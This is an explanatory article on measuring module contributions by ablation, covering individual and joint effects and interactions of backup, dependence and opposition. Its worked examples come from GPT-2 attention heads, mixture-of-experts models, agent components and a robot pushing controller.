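# Measuring What Each Module Contributes: Individual and Joint Ablation in Modular Models

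## Modular models and what removing a module measures

A modular model is a machine-learning model that its designers assembled from separable parts, or modules. A monolithic model is a single network trained as a whole, with no built-in boundaries between functions. The usual way to find out what a module contributes is ablation, which means removing the module and measuring how much worse the model performs. The result is easy to interpret if the modules work independently. In trained networks they often depend on one another, and the result then measures something narrower than the module's overall contribution.

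### What counts as a module

Researchers do not agree on what makes a model modular. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) uses a broad definition, under which a thing is modular if it breaks down into sub-entities. Nearly every neural network meets that definition, since a single layer can count as a module. Measurement needs a narrower definition, so here a module is a part of a model whose boundary the designers fixed and which someone can remove or replace as a unit. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) describes the opposite, a monolithic system, as one big network that takes in all the data and whose internal organisation is determined entirely by training. Its example is an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

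An encoder is a module that turns one kind of input into lists of numbers that the rest of the model can use. A model that answers questions about video might have one encoder for images and another for sound, and an engineer can disconnect the sound encoder without changing the image encoder.

Experts in a mixture-of-experts network are less intuitive. In an ordinary transformer, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through the same feed-forward network at a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, the experts, and a small router that chooses among them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the steps. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's current internal representation $h$, keeps the few experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

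$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_{e \in K} s_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h)$$

Here $K$ is the set of chosen experts, $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is the feed-forward network of expert $e$, and $s_e$ is the weight the router gives it. The other experts are not used for that token.

Modules can also sit outside the network's weights. An agent, which is a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools, may have a memory component that carries observations from one step to the next. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested agents with five such components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection) that could each be turned on or off. These components consist largely of instructions and text in the model's prompt, so one can be removed simply by leaving it out of the prompt.

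The meaning of an ablation result also depends on how the module was added to the model. Designers can train modules jointly with the rest of the model or, as the survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes, attach them later to a network whose weights stay frozen. Removing a module that was attached later restores a network that already worked without it, whereas a jointly trained network may never have run without the module before the ablation.

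### Score, individual effect and joint effect

Ablating a component means removing it, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, and then measuring the model again. Replacement is more common inside a network because later layers still require an input in its place. The choice of replacement value can change the result.

The measurement is a score for how well the model does on a fixed test, where higher is better. Accuracy works as is, but a loss falls as the model improves, so its sign must be reversed first. The notation $v(S)$ means the score when only the modules in the set $S$ are present.

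The individual effect of a module is the drop in score from ablating that module alone. A positive effect means the module helps, and a negative effect means the model does better without it. Tables that list *changes* in score have the opposite signs. The joint effect of two or more modules is the drop from ablating them all together. Individual and joint effects are both drops from ablating a subset of the model's components. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defines a function that gives a model's output after the ablation of any such subset.

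These definitions don't require built-in modules. In post-hoc attribution, the analyst has to choose which parts of a trained model to treat as components, then attributes the model's behaviour to them. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues treated each of an image classifier's 2,306 convolutional filters, which respond to small visual patterns, as a component. They silenced a random tenth of the filters, recorded the difference between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, and repeated this 50,000 times. They then fitted a linear regression to the results, in which each filter's coefficient estimates its contribution to the prediction on a given image.

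Larger groups of neurons can also serve as components. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of neuron groups in the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In all four domains tested, ablating neurons that belonged to the domain reduced accuracy more than ablating neurons from elsewhere. Ablation works on both modular and monolithic models, so the difference between them is who defined the component boundaries and when.

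### Three meanings of "contribution"

Someone who asks what a module contributes may want to know any of these things:

- Does the intact model need this module?
- What can the module do without the others?
- What share of the total belongs to it?

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra as an illustration. If a single string player leaves, the others usually cover for the loss, but if the whole string section leaves, the performance suffers badly. The orchestra can do without one violinist, but this doesn't mean that the violinist can't play or that the strings contribute nothing to the concert.

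An individual ablation tests only whether a module is necessary. The method has a long history in brain research, where physicians inferred a region's role from what patients lost after damage to it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, attribute the authority of such lesion studies to the fact that a lesion indicates whether an element is necessary for a function. The result applies only to the task tested, and only while the rest of the system is intact.

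A module's effect alone is the gain from adding it when the other modules under study are absent. A module can be important in the full model but nearly useless by itself, and training strongly affects whether it can work alone. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and trained it so that only the most strongly responding group stayed active for each image. The groups learned to work alone. In a control version, all groups stayed active during training, and the researchers switched off all but one only afterwards. Those groups also came to favour particular kinds of image, but they relied on one another.

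The most common rule for dividing the total into shares is the Shapley value, which averages a module's marginal effect over all the orders in which the modules could be added. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to agents, on the grounds that quantifying each module's contribution to overall performance "remains a significant challenge".

Need and share can differ a great deal. Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Neuron 0 seemed to matter very little when they silenced neurons one at a time, but it ranked first when they silenced neurons in many combinations and computed Shapley values. These were single neurons rather than modules defined by a designer, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

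Liu's agents are a milder example with real modules. On 100 school mathematics problems, an agent with all five components got 24% right and the same agent without planning got 42%, so planning had an individual effect of −18 percentage points. Its Shapley value was about −6 points, which is smaller in size because it also averages over agents with fewer components, in which planning reduced accuracy less. With so few problems, neither figure is precise.

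### Why people expect modules to be readable

If each module had one job that a person could name, its contribution would be easy to interpret. Sun and Guyon list interpretability among the advantages of modular design, since each module could receive its own interpretable sub-task and engineers could find and repair a fault in one place. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) makes a similar case for perception, partly by analogy with specialised regions of the brain. *RouterInterp* (2026) illustrates this hope for mixture-of-experts models with an expert that processes medical text and supplies medical knowledge whenever the input concerns healthcare.

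A boundary in the architecture doesn't secure any of this. It fixes where a module is, and training determines what the module does.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested the point in a setting that should have favoured separate functions. They built a network from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module its own handwritten digit. The network had to recognise both digits, but the modules needed to exchange only one bit, which indicated whether a digit was odd or even. They then varied the fraction of possible connections that existed between the modules. They measured specialisation in several ways, including ablation. Masking a specialised module should ruin recognition of one digit but not the other.

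Specialisation stayed weak even in networks that a standard index rated as highly modular, and it rose sharply only when almost no connections between the modules were left. By the researchers' formula, the "highly modular" range begins where roughly one in nine of the possible connections between modules exists, so even sparse connections were enough to blur the division of labour. This is a toy network, and large models could behave differently. The results are somewhat encouraging for encoders, because the modules specialised more when their inputs came from separate sets of letters, which the researchers compare to combining sight and sound.

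Mittal and colleagues studied the same question with about 20,000 small models. They generated data from known rules, between 2 and 32 per task, and gave each modular model as many modules as there were rules, so that each module could handle one rule. Models in which the researchers assigned each rule to a module usually did best. Models that had to learn the assignment did not arrive at this one-to-one division. Some of their modules went nearly unused while others covered several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. These models still generally beat monolithic ones, though often by little.

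The evidence on whether the expert modules in large language models specialise is mixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that texts from different domains tend to activate markedly different sets of experts, so some specialisation exists, but it doesn't follow categories that people would recognise. When two different models answered the same question, the overlap in their experts was about 60%, no higher than for two unrelated questions. *RouterInterp* adds that real text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so many categories have to share an expert, and those that do need not resemble each other. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites evidence that experts contribute to a common internal space instead of working in isolation. However, much of this research records which experts switch on, which doesn't show whether removing them would harm the model's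 performance.

Training can lead modules to take on recognisable roles. In Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifier, classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. They contrast this with an earlier method that concentrated a network's connections inside predefined groups. That method produced clear boundaries between groups, but the groups did not reliably become more specialised than those in ordinary networks.

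### A model with two modules

We can learn little about what modules do from their boundaries alone, so we use ablation to find out. The smallest model in which ablation can mislead has two modules, A and B, and a remainder that always stays in place, such as the layers that combine the two outputs. This model has four possible states: both modules present, A only, B only, and neither. Even with neither module, the remainder still runs and may get a fair score by producing the most common answer.

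Each kind of effect compares two of these states. The individual effect of A is the difference between the model with both modules and the model with only B. The effect of A alone is the difference between the model with only A and the model with neither module. The joint effect is the difference between the model with both modules and the model with neither.

Someone who ablates A, restores it, and then ablates B has run the model with both modules, with only B, and with only A, but never with neither. This is common practice. Liu notes that earlier work on agents removed components one at a time at best. Testing every combination takes many runs, since each additional module doubles the number of combinations, and Liu's five components already make 32. But if neither ablation changes the score, A and B might both be useless, or they might do the same essential job, which either can do alone.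 To tell these cases apart, someone has to remove both modules at once.

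## How removing one module at a time can reverse its apparent effect

In the two-module model, the score with neither module can be the one that matters most. Take these invented scores:

| Modules present | Notation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $v(AB)$ | 80 |
| A only | $v(A)$ | 78 |
| B only | $v(B)$ | 82 |
| neither | $v(\text{none})$ | 60 |

Ablating A raises the score from 80 to 82, so A's individual effect is −2 and the module looks slightly harmful. Ablating B lowers the score to 78, an individual effect of +2. Ablating both lowers it to 60, a joint effect of 20. When B is absent, adding A raises the score from 60 to 78, a gain of 18. An engineer who ran only the individual ablations would conclude that neither module does much, and might delete A.

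### The algebra of two modules

Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the individual effects and $J$ for the joint effect:

$$e_A = v(AB) - v(B), \qquad e_B = v(AB) - v(A), \qquad J = v(AB) - v(\text{none})$$

The interaction $I$ is the joint effect minus both individual effects:

$$I = J - e_A - e_B = v(A) + v(B) - v(AB) - v(\text{none})$$

In the example this is 78 + 82 − 80 − 60 = 20. (It equals the joint effect only because the two individual effects happen to cancel.) If we now add $I$ to A's individual effect, $v(AB)$ and $v(B)$ drop out:

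$$e_A + I = v(A) - v(\text{none})$$

The right-hand side is A's effect when B is absent, so the interaction is the amount by which removing B changes A's effect. The same holds with A and B swapped. A's effect goes from −2 to −2 + 20 = 18, and B's goes from 2 to 2 + 20 = 22.

Each module contributes more once the other is gone if the interaction is positive, and less if it is negative. For example, if two modules work only as a pair, ablating either one removes the whole gain, so the individual effects add up to twice the joint effect and neither module contributes anything alone. When the interaction is zero, the individual effects add up to the joint effect, and A's measured effect is the same whether or not B is present.

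Some researchers use the opposite sign. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which describes a recommendation system, adds the score with both components to the score with neither, then subtracts the scores with each component alone. A positive result means that the gain from both components together is larger than the sum of their separate gains, which is a negative interaction in this report.

The interaction reverses A's individual effect in the full model when it has the opposite sign to that effect and is larger in size. A module that looks harmful in the full model therefore helps by itself if the interaction lowers performance by more than the apparent loss, as 20 is larger than 2 in the example. A module that looks helpful can also do harm by itself, if the interaction raises performance by more than the module alone lowers it.

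The apparent effects of both modules can reverse at once. If $v(A)$ were 82 instead of 78, removing either module alone would raise the score by 2 points, but removing both would still lower it by 20.

An interaction with the same sign as a module's individual effect can't reverse that effect, however large the interaction is. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes an example from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing one unit improved accuracy on one digit by 3.14 percentage points, and removing another improved it by 0.45. Removing both improved it by 5.16, more than the sum. The units' individual effects on accuracy and their interaction are all negative, so each unit looks harmful on that digit whether or not the other is present.

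Measuring only the joint effect doesn't always reveal an interaction. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use the function XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, to show how the sign of one input's effect can depend on the other. A model would behave this way if it scored 1 with either module alone and 0 with both or neither. Someone who measured only the joint effect would get 0 and conclude that the pair was irrelevant, although each module's effect is +1 when the other is absent and −1 when it is present.

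### Sign reversals in a trained network

These reversals occur in trained networks. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured them in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Attention heads move information between tokens. They aren't designed modules, but the same algebra applies.

The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. The researchers measured performance as the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its output on a second prompt that had the same template but different names, none of them repeated, using 1,000 pairs of prompts.

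One head, L9H6, had an individual effect of −0.473, ranking 142nd of the 144 heads. To estimate its effect alone, the researchers ran the whole model on the second prompt and restored only this head's output from the first. Its effect was then +1.085, ranking second. The 95% intervals were about ±0.03 and ±0.06, so sampling error can't explain the change of sign. Even in this test of the head "alone", the other heads were still running, on a prompt that lacks the relevant information.

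A second result from the same work maps more directly onto the four states. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit responsible for this task. If we treat those 26 heads as one module and the other 118 as a second, the measured effects are:

| Heads ablated | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| the 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| the other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| all 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head hurts performance less than ablating the circuit alone. The interaction is −2.52, so the effect of the other 118 heads changes from +1.44 when the circuit is present to 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08 when it is absent. These heads therefore appear to help when tested only in the intact model, but appear to push the model towards the wrong name when tested only after the circuit is removed.

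One head in layer 11 shows the opposite reversal. Its effect is −0.36 in the intact model but +0.24 once the three heads that copy the right name into the answer are removed, so its interaction with that group is +0.60.

All these figures are averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the effect of removing that head alone varied between prompts by more than its mean, so an effect that reverses on average may not reverse on every prompt.

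### Two modules can't swap places

A sign reversal in a two-module model never changes which module comes out ahead. The gap between the individual effects is

$$e_A - e_B = [v(AB) - v(B)] - [v(AB) - v(A)] = v(A) - v(B)$$

and the gap between the effects alone is

$$[v(A) - v(\text{none})] - [v(B) - v(\text{none})] = v(A) - v(B)$$

Both comparisons reduce to the same difference, so the order of the modules and the gap between them stay the same. In the first example, B leads A by 4 points in both comparisons, at 2 against −2 in one and 22 against 18 in the other. The interaction shifts both modules' effects by the same amount.

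The ratio between the effects is much less stable than their order. A's effect is −1 times B's in the full model and about 0.82 times B's when each is alone. A claim such as "B matters twice as much as A" can therefore hold in one setting and fail in the other, even though the order is the same in both.

The proof also assumes that the ranking uses signed effects, so its guarantee does not hold when analysts rank modules by absolute effect size. For example, if the individual effects in the full model were −3 for A and +2 for B, and the interaction were 20, A would rank first by absolute size. But the effect of each module alone would be 17 for A and 22 for B, so B would rank first.

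### With three modules the order can change

The guarantee no longer holds with a third module. Suppose a model has three modules, A, B and C, and scores 50 without any of them. A and B are interchangeable, so adding either one or both raises the score by 30 points. C adds 5 points whatever else is present.

| Modules present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| C | 55 |
| A, or B, or A and B | 80 |
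| A and C, or B and C | 85 |
| A, B and C | 85 |

Ablating A leaves B and C, which still score 85, so A's individual effect is 0. The same is true of B. Ablating C lowers the score from 85 to 80, an individual effect of 5. Individual ablation therefore ranks C first and suggests that A and B contribute nothing. But removing A and B together lowers the score from 85 to 55, a loss of 30. Measured alone, A and B each contribute 30 points and C contributes 5, which reverses the ranking.

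The two-module proof fails here because B can now change the comparison between A and C. Alone, A leads C by $v(A) - v(C)$, which is 25 points. In the full model, the comparison becomes $v(AB) - v(BC)$, which is −5. The change between them is

$$[v(AB) - v(BC)] - [v(A) - v(C)] = [v(AB) - v(A)] - [v(BC) - v(C)]$$

The right-hand side is what B adds to A minus what B adds to C. B adds nothing to A and 30 points to C, so A loses 30 points relative to C, which is more than its lead of 25. In general, A falls behind C when the third module adds more to C than to A by a margin larger than A's original lead, even if no module is harmful.

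The same example shows why it's risky to delete several modules based on one table of individual effects. An engineer who deleted every module with an effect of 0 would delete both A and B. Deleting A first and then measuring again would avoid this mistake, because B's individual effect would have risen from 0 to 30.

Building up from the bottom has a different problem. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering researchers, describes two basic designs. Leave-one-out removes each component from the full system, and add-one-in starts from a baseline and adds components one by one. Leave-one-out gives the individual effects. The first step of add-one-in gives an effect alone, but the later steps depend on what came before. In the first two-module example, adding A and then B credits A with 18 points and B with 2, while adding B and then A credits B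 with 22 and A with −2. (The Shapley value averages these credits.)

Ranks can also change greatly in language models, which have many more than three components, though on some tasks they barely change. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models, first by the effect of ablating each head individually and then by each head's effect alone. On a task about singular and plural verbs, where the two prompts in a pair differed by a single word, the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.996 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation was only 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on a task about years in GPT-2 XL.

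### Checking the sum against the joint effect

Measuring every combination often takes too much computation. MacLeod and colleagues point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is in effect assuming that they are zero. As a check that takes less computation, they suggest ablating a set of components together and comparing the loss with the sum of the losses from ablating each one separately. If the two differ, some of the components interact, though the check can't identify which. If they match, either there are no interactions or they cancel out.

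*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports this comparison for eleven heads that work on the name task in GPT-2 small. The damage from ablating them together was 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding up their individual effects. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect roughly matched the sum, which suggests that strong interactions are concentrated among particular components.

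Ignoring an interaction also makes predictions worse. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes models that predict the score on the name task after various sets of heads are ablated. One model summed the effects of different groups of heads, and its average error on sets it had not been fitted to was 0.386. Including one term for the interaction between two of the groups reduced the error by about a third, to 0.259.

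Researchers often infer that components interact without comparing the joint loss with the sum of the individual losses. *NoeVera* (2026) describes an agent that combines several ways of searching documents with a simulator. Removing any single component lowered its overall score by at most 0.03, whereas replacing the whole scheme that coordinates them lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. The paper concludes that the gains come from components acting together. But four separate ablations of the search routes lowered the score by 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, and these losses alone add up to 0.10. No single component accounts for the gain, but these figures are consistent with components that contribute independently.

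*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) provides stronger but still inconclusive evidence that components interact. The system labels overhead images by land use, and its developers removed four components one at a time. The losses added up to 0.0284 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, less than a third of the system's total improvement. The developers suggest that the components overlap, so the others compensate when one is missing. But they never trained a version without all four, so the rest of the improvement could come from something else that changed. They also ran each configuration only once.

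### A robot controller with three modules

A published table for DCDP (Dynamic Closed-Loop Diffusion Policy) closely resembles the invented examples. DCDP controls a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The underlying policy plans a short sequence of actions and carries out eight of them before observing the scene again. DCDP corrects those actions as they are carried out, using recent changes in the scene.

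Its developers ablated three parts of the correction system. Temporal attention weighs recent frames, and cross-attention combines changes between frames with that history. The third part, a differential loss, is a training objective for predicting those changes, so it isn't strictly a module. After each removal, they retrained the system's feature extractor, so each row below describes a newly trained version. In the static test only the robot moves the block, and in the dynamic test an outside force also pushes it in a constant direction.

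| Version | Static success (%) | Dynamic success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 92.50 | 77.60 |
| Without temporal attention | 92.05 | 73.59 |
| Without differential loss | 92.31 | 73.50 |
| Without cross-attention | 93.36 | 68.23 |
| None of the three | 88.40 | 58.20 |

In the static test, the individual effects are 0.45 for temporal attention, 0.19 for the differential loss and −0.86 for cross-attention. The joint effect of the three parts is 4.10, but their individual effects add up to −0.22, which would wrongly imply that together they make the model slightly worse. In the dynamic test, the individual effects are 4.01, 4.10 and 9.37, which add up to 17.48, about 90% of the joint effect of 19.40.

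In the static column, cross-attention looks harmful in the full system, but the table can't establish whether its effect would reverse and help by itself. The developers tested five of the eight possible combinations of the three parts, and none had cross-attention alone. The five scores would fit just as well if the effect never changed sign, with cross-attention lowering the score by 0.86 points in every combination and the other two parts substituting for each other.

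The scores in the last row are the same as those of the original policy without any correction, so they were probably measured on that policy. If so, the 4.10 points also include whatever the rest of the correction system contributes, such as the component that encodes and decodes the actions.

Noise is another concern, because the table has no error bars and the developers report no repeated training runs. They describe tests from 50 fixed starting positions. If each test simply passed or failed, every score would be a multiple of 2%, but one reported score is 92.05%. The figures may therefore come from more trials or average a continuous score. The original *Diffusion Policy* (2023) scored this task by how much of the target area the block covered, averaged over 50 starting positions and three training runs.

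We can still estimate how much noise to expect. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ independent trials, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the formula that *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) uses for a real robot on a similar pushing task. With 50 trials and a success rate of 92.5%, it comes to 3.7 points. The difference between two such scores is noisier:

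| Static effect | Size (points) | Standard error, 50 trials | Standard error, 1,500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention removed | −0.86 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| All three removed | 4.10 | 5.9 | 1.1 |

With 50 trials, neither effect is distinguishable from noise. The second column of errors uses 1,500 trials because *Diffusion Policy* averaged results over about that many, counting several saved versions of each training run. With that many independent trials, the joint effect would be clear, but the apparent harm from cross-attention would still be within one standard error. The true noise could be smaller than these estimates, because all versions were tested from the same starting positions and a continuous score varies less than success or failure, or larger, because retraining adds variation that the formula leaves out. The static results therefore don't demonstrate a reversal. They also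 don't support the developers' conclusion that every module contributes positively, at least for cross-attention when nothing disturbs the block.

A similar pattern appears in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which does report variation between runs. The paper tests four add-ons for an agent that writes input files for GEOS, a geoscience simulator. To separate each add-on's own effect from its interactions with the others, it runs nine of the sixteen possible combinations three times each and scores the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to a correct version.

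One of these combinations has three add-ons: a compulsory file check before the agent can finish, an optional check it can use at any time, and a sheet of reminders. It scored 0.911 on the validation tasks. Removing only the compulsory check raised the score to 0.921, removing only the optional check raised it to 0.919, and removing only the reminders raised it to 0.917. Each add-on therefore looks harmful, yet removing all three lowered the score to 0.910. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.004 to 0.024, so these differences are too small to interpret.

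On a harder set of tasks, the same three add-ons had a joint effect of 0.063. Removing only the compulsory check lowered the score by 0.015, and removing only the reminders lowered it by 0.002. The designers did not test removing only the optional check on these tasks. These results look more like overlap between components, but the agent without add-ons had a standard deviation of 0.081, largely because one run produced an unreadable file and scored zero on that task.

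## Why modules interact: backup, dependence and opposition

The interaction between two modules measures how much the effect of one depends on the other, but it doesn't explain why. Studies of trained networks point to three causes: one part can compensate for the loss of another (backup), one part can rely on another's output (dependence), or two parts can push the model's output in opposite directions (opposition). Most of these studies examine attention heads or layers in ordinary transformers, not modules designed for separate jobs.

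These invented scores show how each cause affects a model with two modules, A and B:

| Pattern | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: either module can do the whole job | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Dependence: B needs A's output, and A matters only through B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Fixed opposition: A adds 10 and B subtracts 4 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
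| Proportional opposition: A adds 10 and B subtracts 40% of whatever A adds | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

A negative interaction points to dependence, but a positive one could mean either backup or proportional opposition. In the table, those two can be told apart by what B contributes by itself, which is 10 if B is a backup and nothing if it only subtracts from A.

### Backup

Two modules back each other up when either can supply what the other provides. Removing one reduces performance only a little, but removing both reduces it a lot, so the interaction is positive.

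This can happen in two ways. The score may level off because A already makes the right answer nearly certain, leaving B little to add even if B's output is the same with or without A. Or B's output may change when A is missing. This happens easily in transformers because each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Removing a component therefore changes the input to everything after it.

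Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a partial overlap between two feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Its score was the average raw score for two-digit endings above 32, minus the average for endings up to 32. The researchers ablated a layer by replacing its output with its average over prompts in which the first year ended in 01. Ablating layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891, but ablating both together lowered it by 1.107. The difference, 0.216 (95% interval ±0.013), is the interaction. Layer 1's effect therefore rises from 0.374 to 0.590 when layer 2 is ablated.

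The overlap is much larger among the eleven heads that *Conditional Co-Ablation* examined on the name task. Three of these are primary heads, which copy the right name into the answer. The other eight are heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups. The intact model prefers the right name by a margin of 2.57, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports these drops:

| Heads removed | Sum of individual effects | Joint effect |
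|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat the primary heads as one module and the backups as another, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the primary heads worsens performance by 0.28 when the backups are in place and by 1.00 when they are absent.

Comparing a joint effect with the sum of individual effects also has a weakness, because it detects interactions only among the components tested. In the first row, the two figures for the three primary heads almost match, at 0.28 and 0.30, so an analyst who tested only those heads would find no sign of their interaction with the backups.

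A further experiment helps separate the two kinds of backup. After removing the primary heads, the researchers held the eight backups at the outputs they produced in the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. This lowered the margin by another 0.57. Removing the backups entirely would have lowered it by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02. So a little over half of what the backups contribute after the removal comes from a change in their output, and the rest comes from output they were already producing. This split is approximate because the researchers didn't design the two measurements to be combined.

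### How conditional co-ablation finds backups

The researchers who first mapped this circuit found the backups by removing groups of heads that they already suspected of doing the same job. Conditional co-ablation is a more systematic search, although the analyst must still supply the primary set. It works as follows:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its raw scores for every possible next token.
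2. Ablate each remaining head individually and record how the scores change.
3. Restore everything, ablate the whole primary set together, and record the scores again as a new baseline.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head in turn and record the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of each head's effect in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

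The size of an effect covers the whole vocabulary rather than just the two names. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the raw score of token $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, the size is

$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = \sum_i p_i \,(\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \sum_i p_i \,\delta_i$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the changes, weighted by probability. A change that raises every token's score equally counts as zero, because it leaves the model's probabilities as they were.

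Step 5 is necessary because a head that was always important may have a large effect in step 4 for that reason alone. Ranking heads by step 4 alone recovered the known backups much less well. For GPT-2 small, the search takes 283 rounds of evaluation beyond the intact run, two for each of the 141 remaining heads and one for the shared baseline. Testing each remaining head against each primary head separately would take 567 rounds and would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

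The change in a head's effect between steps 2 and 4 is its interaction with the whole primary set. The final ranking differs slightly because it compares only the sizes of the two effects, so a head whose effect reversed direction but stayed the same size would score zero.

The method ranked a random backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for individual ablation and 50% for chance. Four of the eight known backups were in its top eight. As a control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the real primary set in depth and in the disruption they caused. When these sets were used in place of the real primary set, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage this does.

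This test is somewhat circular because the original researchers had also identified the backup heads by removing the primary heads. The new study therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model, choosing heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. On that set, the method scored 98.3% and individual ablation scored 44.4%, which is below chance.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. The researchers ran twelve other tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of primary head and three forms of prompt, and measured how much each head compensated. The ranking correlated positively with compensation in eleven of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

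A head's label is also an unreliable guide to whether it acts as a backup, because two components can do similar work without either becoming more important when the other is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the same eight heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its output from another prompt instead of with zero. Four of the eight behave like the primary heads, but for three of those four, removing the primary heads changed the head's effect by less than 0.02. The effect of a different head, which attends equally to both names, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

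### Dependence

When one module feeds another, removing the first also removes useful input to the second. Suppose that A adds $a$ points directly and also supplies information that B uses to add another $b$ points. Removing A lowers the score by $a + b$, removing B lowers it by $b$, and removing both lowers it by $a + b$. The individual effects count the $b$ points twice, so the interaction is $-b$.

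The early feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small show this pattern on the year task. The researchers who first studied the task described these layers as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that layer 2 doesn't rely on layer 1. If that were the whole story, every pair in the chain would have a negative interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all six pairs:

| Pair of layers | Interaction |
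|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

Layer 0 fits the description well. Removing it cuts layer 1's effect from 0.374 to 0.088 and layer 2's from 0.517 to 0.126, about three-quarters in each case. However, layer 2 has a positive interaction with both of its neighbours, even though layer 3 relies on it in the original account. The same layer can therefore depend on one component and overlap with another. A pairwise interaction measures only the balance of dependence and overlap, so the small value for layers 1 and 3 could mean that the layers hardly affect each other or that these two effects nearly cancel.

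Dependence is just as consistent on the name task. Some early heads detect that one name appears twice, and four later heads use this information to steer the model away from the repeated name. The interaction between an early head and a steering head is negative in all 36 pairs, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. In the pair with the strongest interaction, removing the steering head cuts the early head's effect from 1.08 to 0.58.

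Adding components one at a time to an empty model tends to underrate those that depend on others, such as these early heads. The early head in that pair has the second-largest individual effect in the model, at 1.08, but its effect alone, with every other head running on a prompt that contains no repeated name, is 0.02. Removing components from a full model tends to underrate those with backups. The most important of the three heads that copy the right name has an effect alone of 2.58 but an individual effect of only 0.29.

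### Opposition

Two modules can oppose each other without interacting. If A always adds 10 points and B always subtracts 4, individual ablation correctly measures their effects as 10 and −4, which add up to the joint effect of 6. The joint ablation is misleading here, because two large opposing effects can cancel and leave a small total.

In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found opposing groups of attention heads in five models that answer questions about images. They studied questions with a false premise, such as what colour the dog is when the picture has no dog. A model hallucinates when it goes along with the premise.

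The researchers first scored each head separately. They ran the model on the misleading question, then replaced one head's output with its output on a neutral question about the same image. They classified the head as driving hallucination if the replacement made the false answer less likely relative to the true one, and as resisting hallucination if it made the false answer more likely. Each score is an average over 256 examples.

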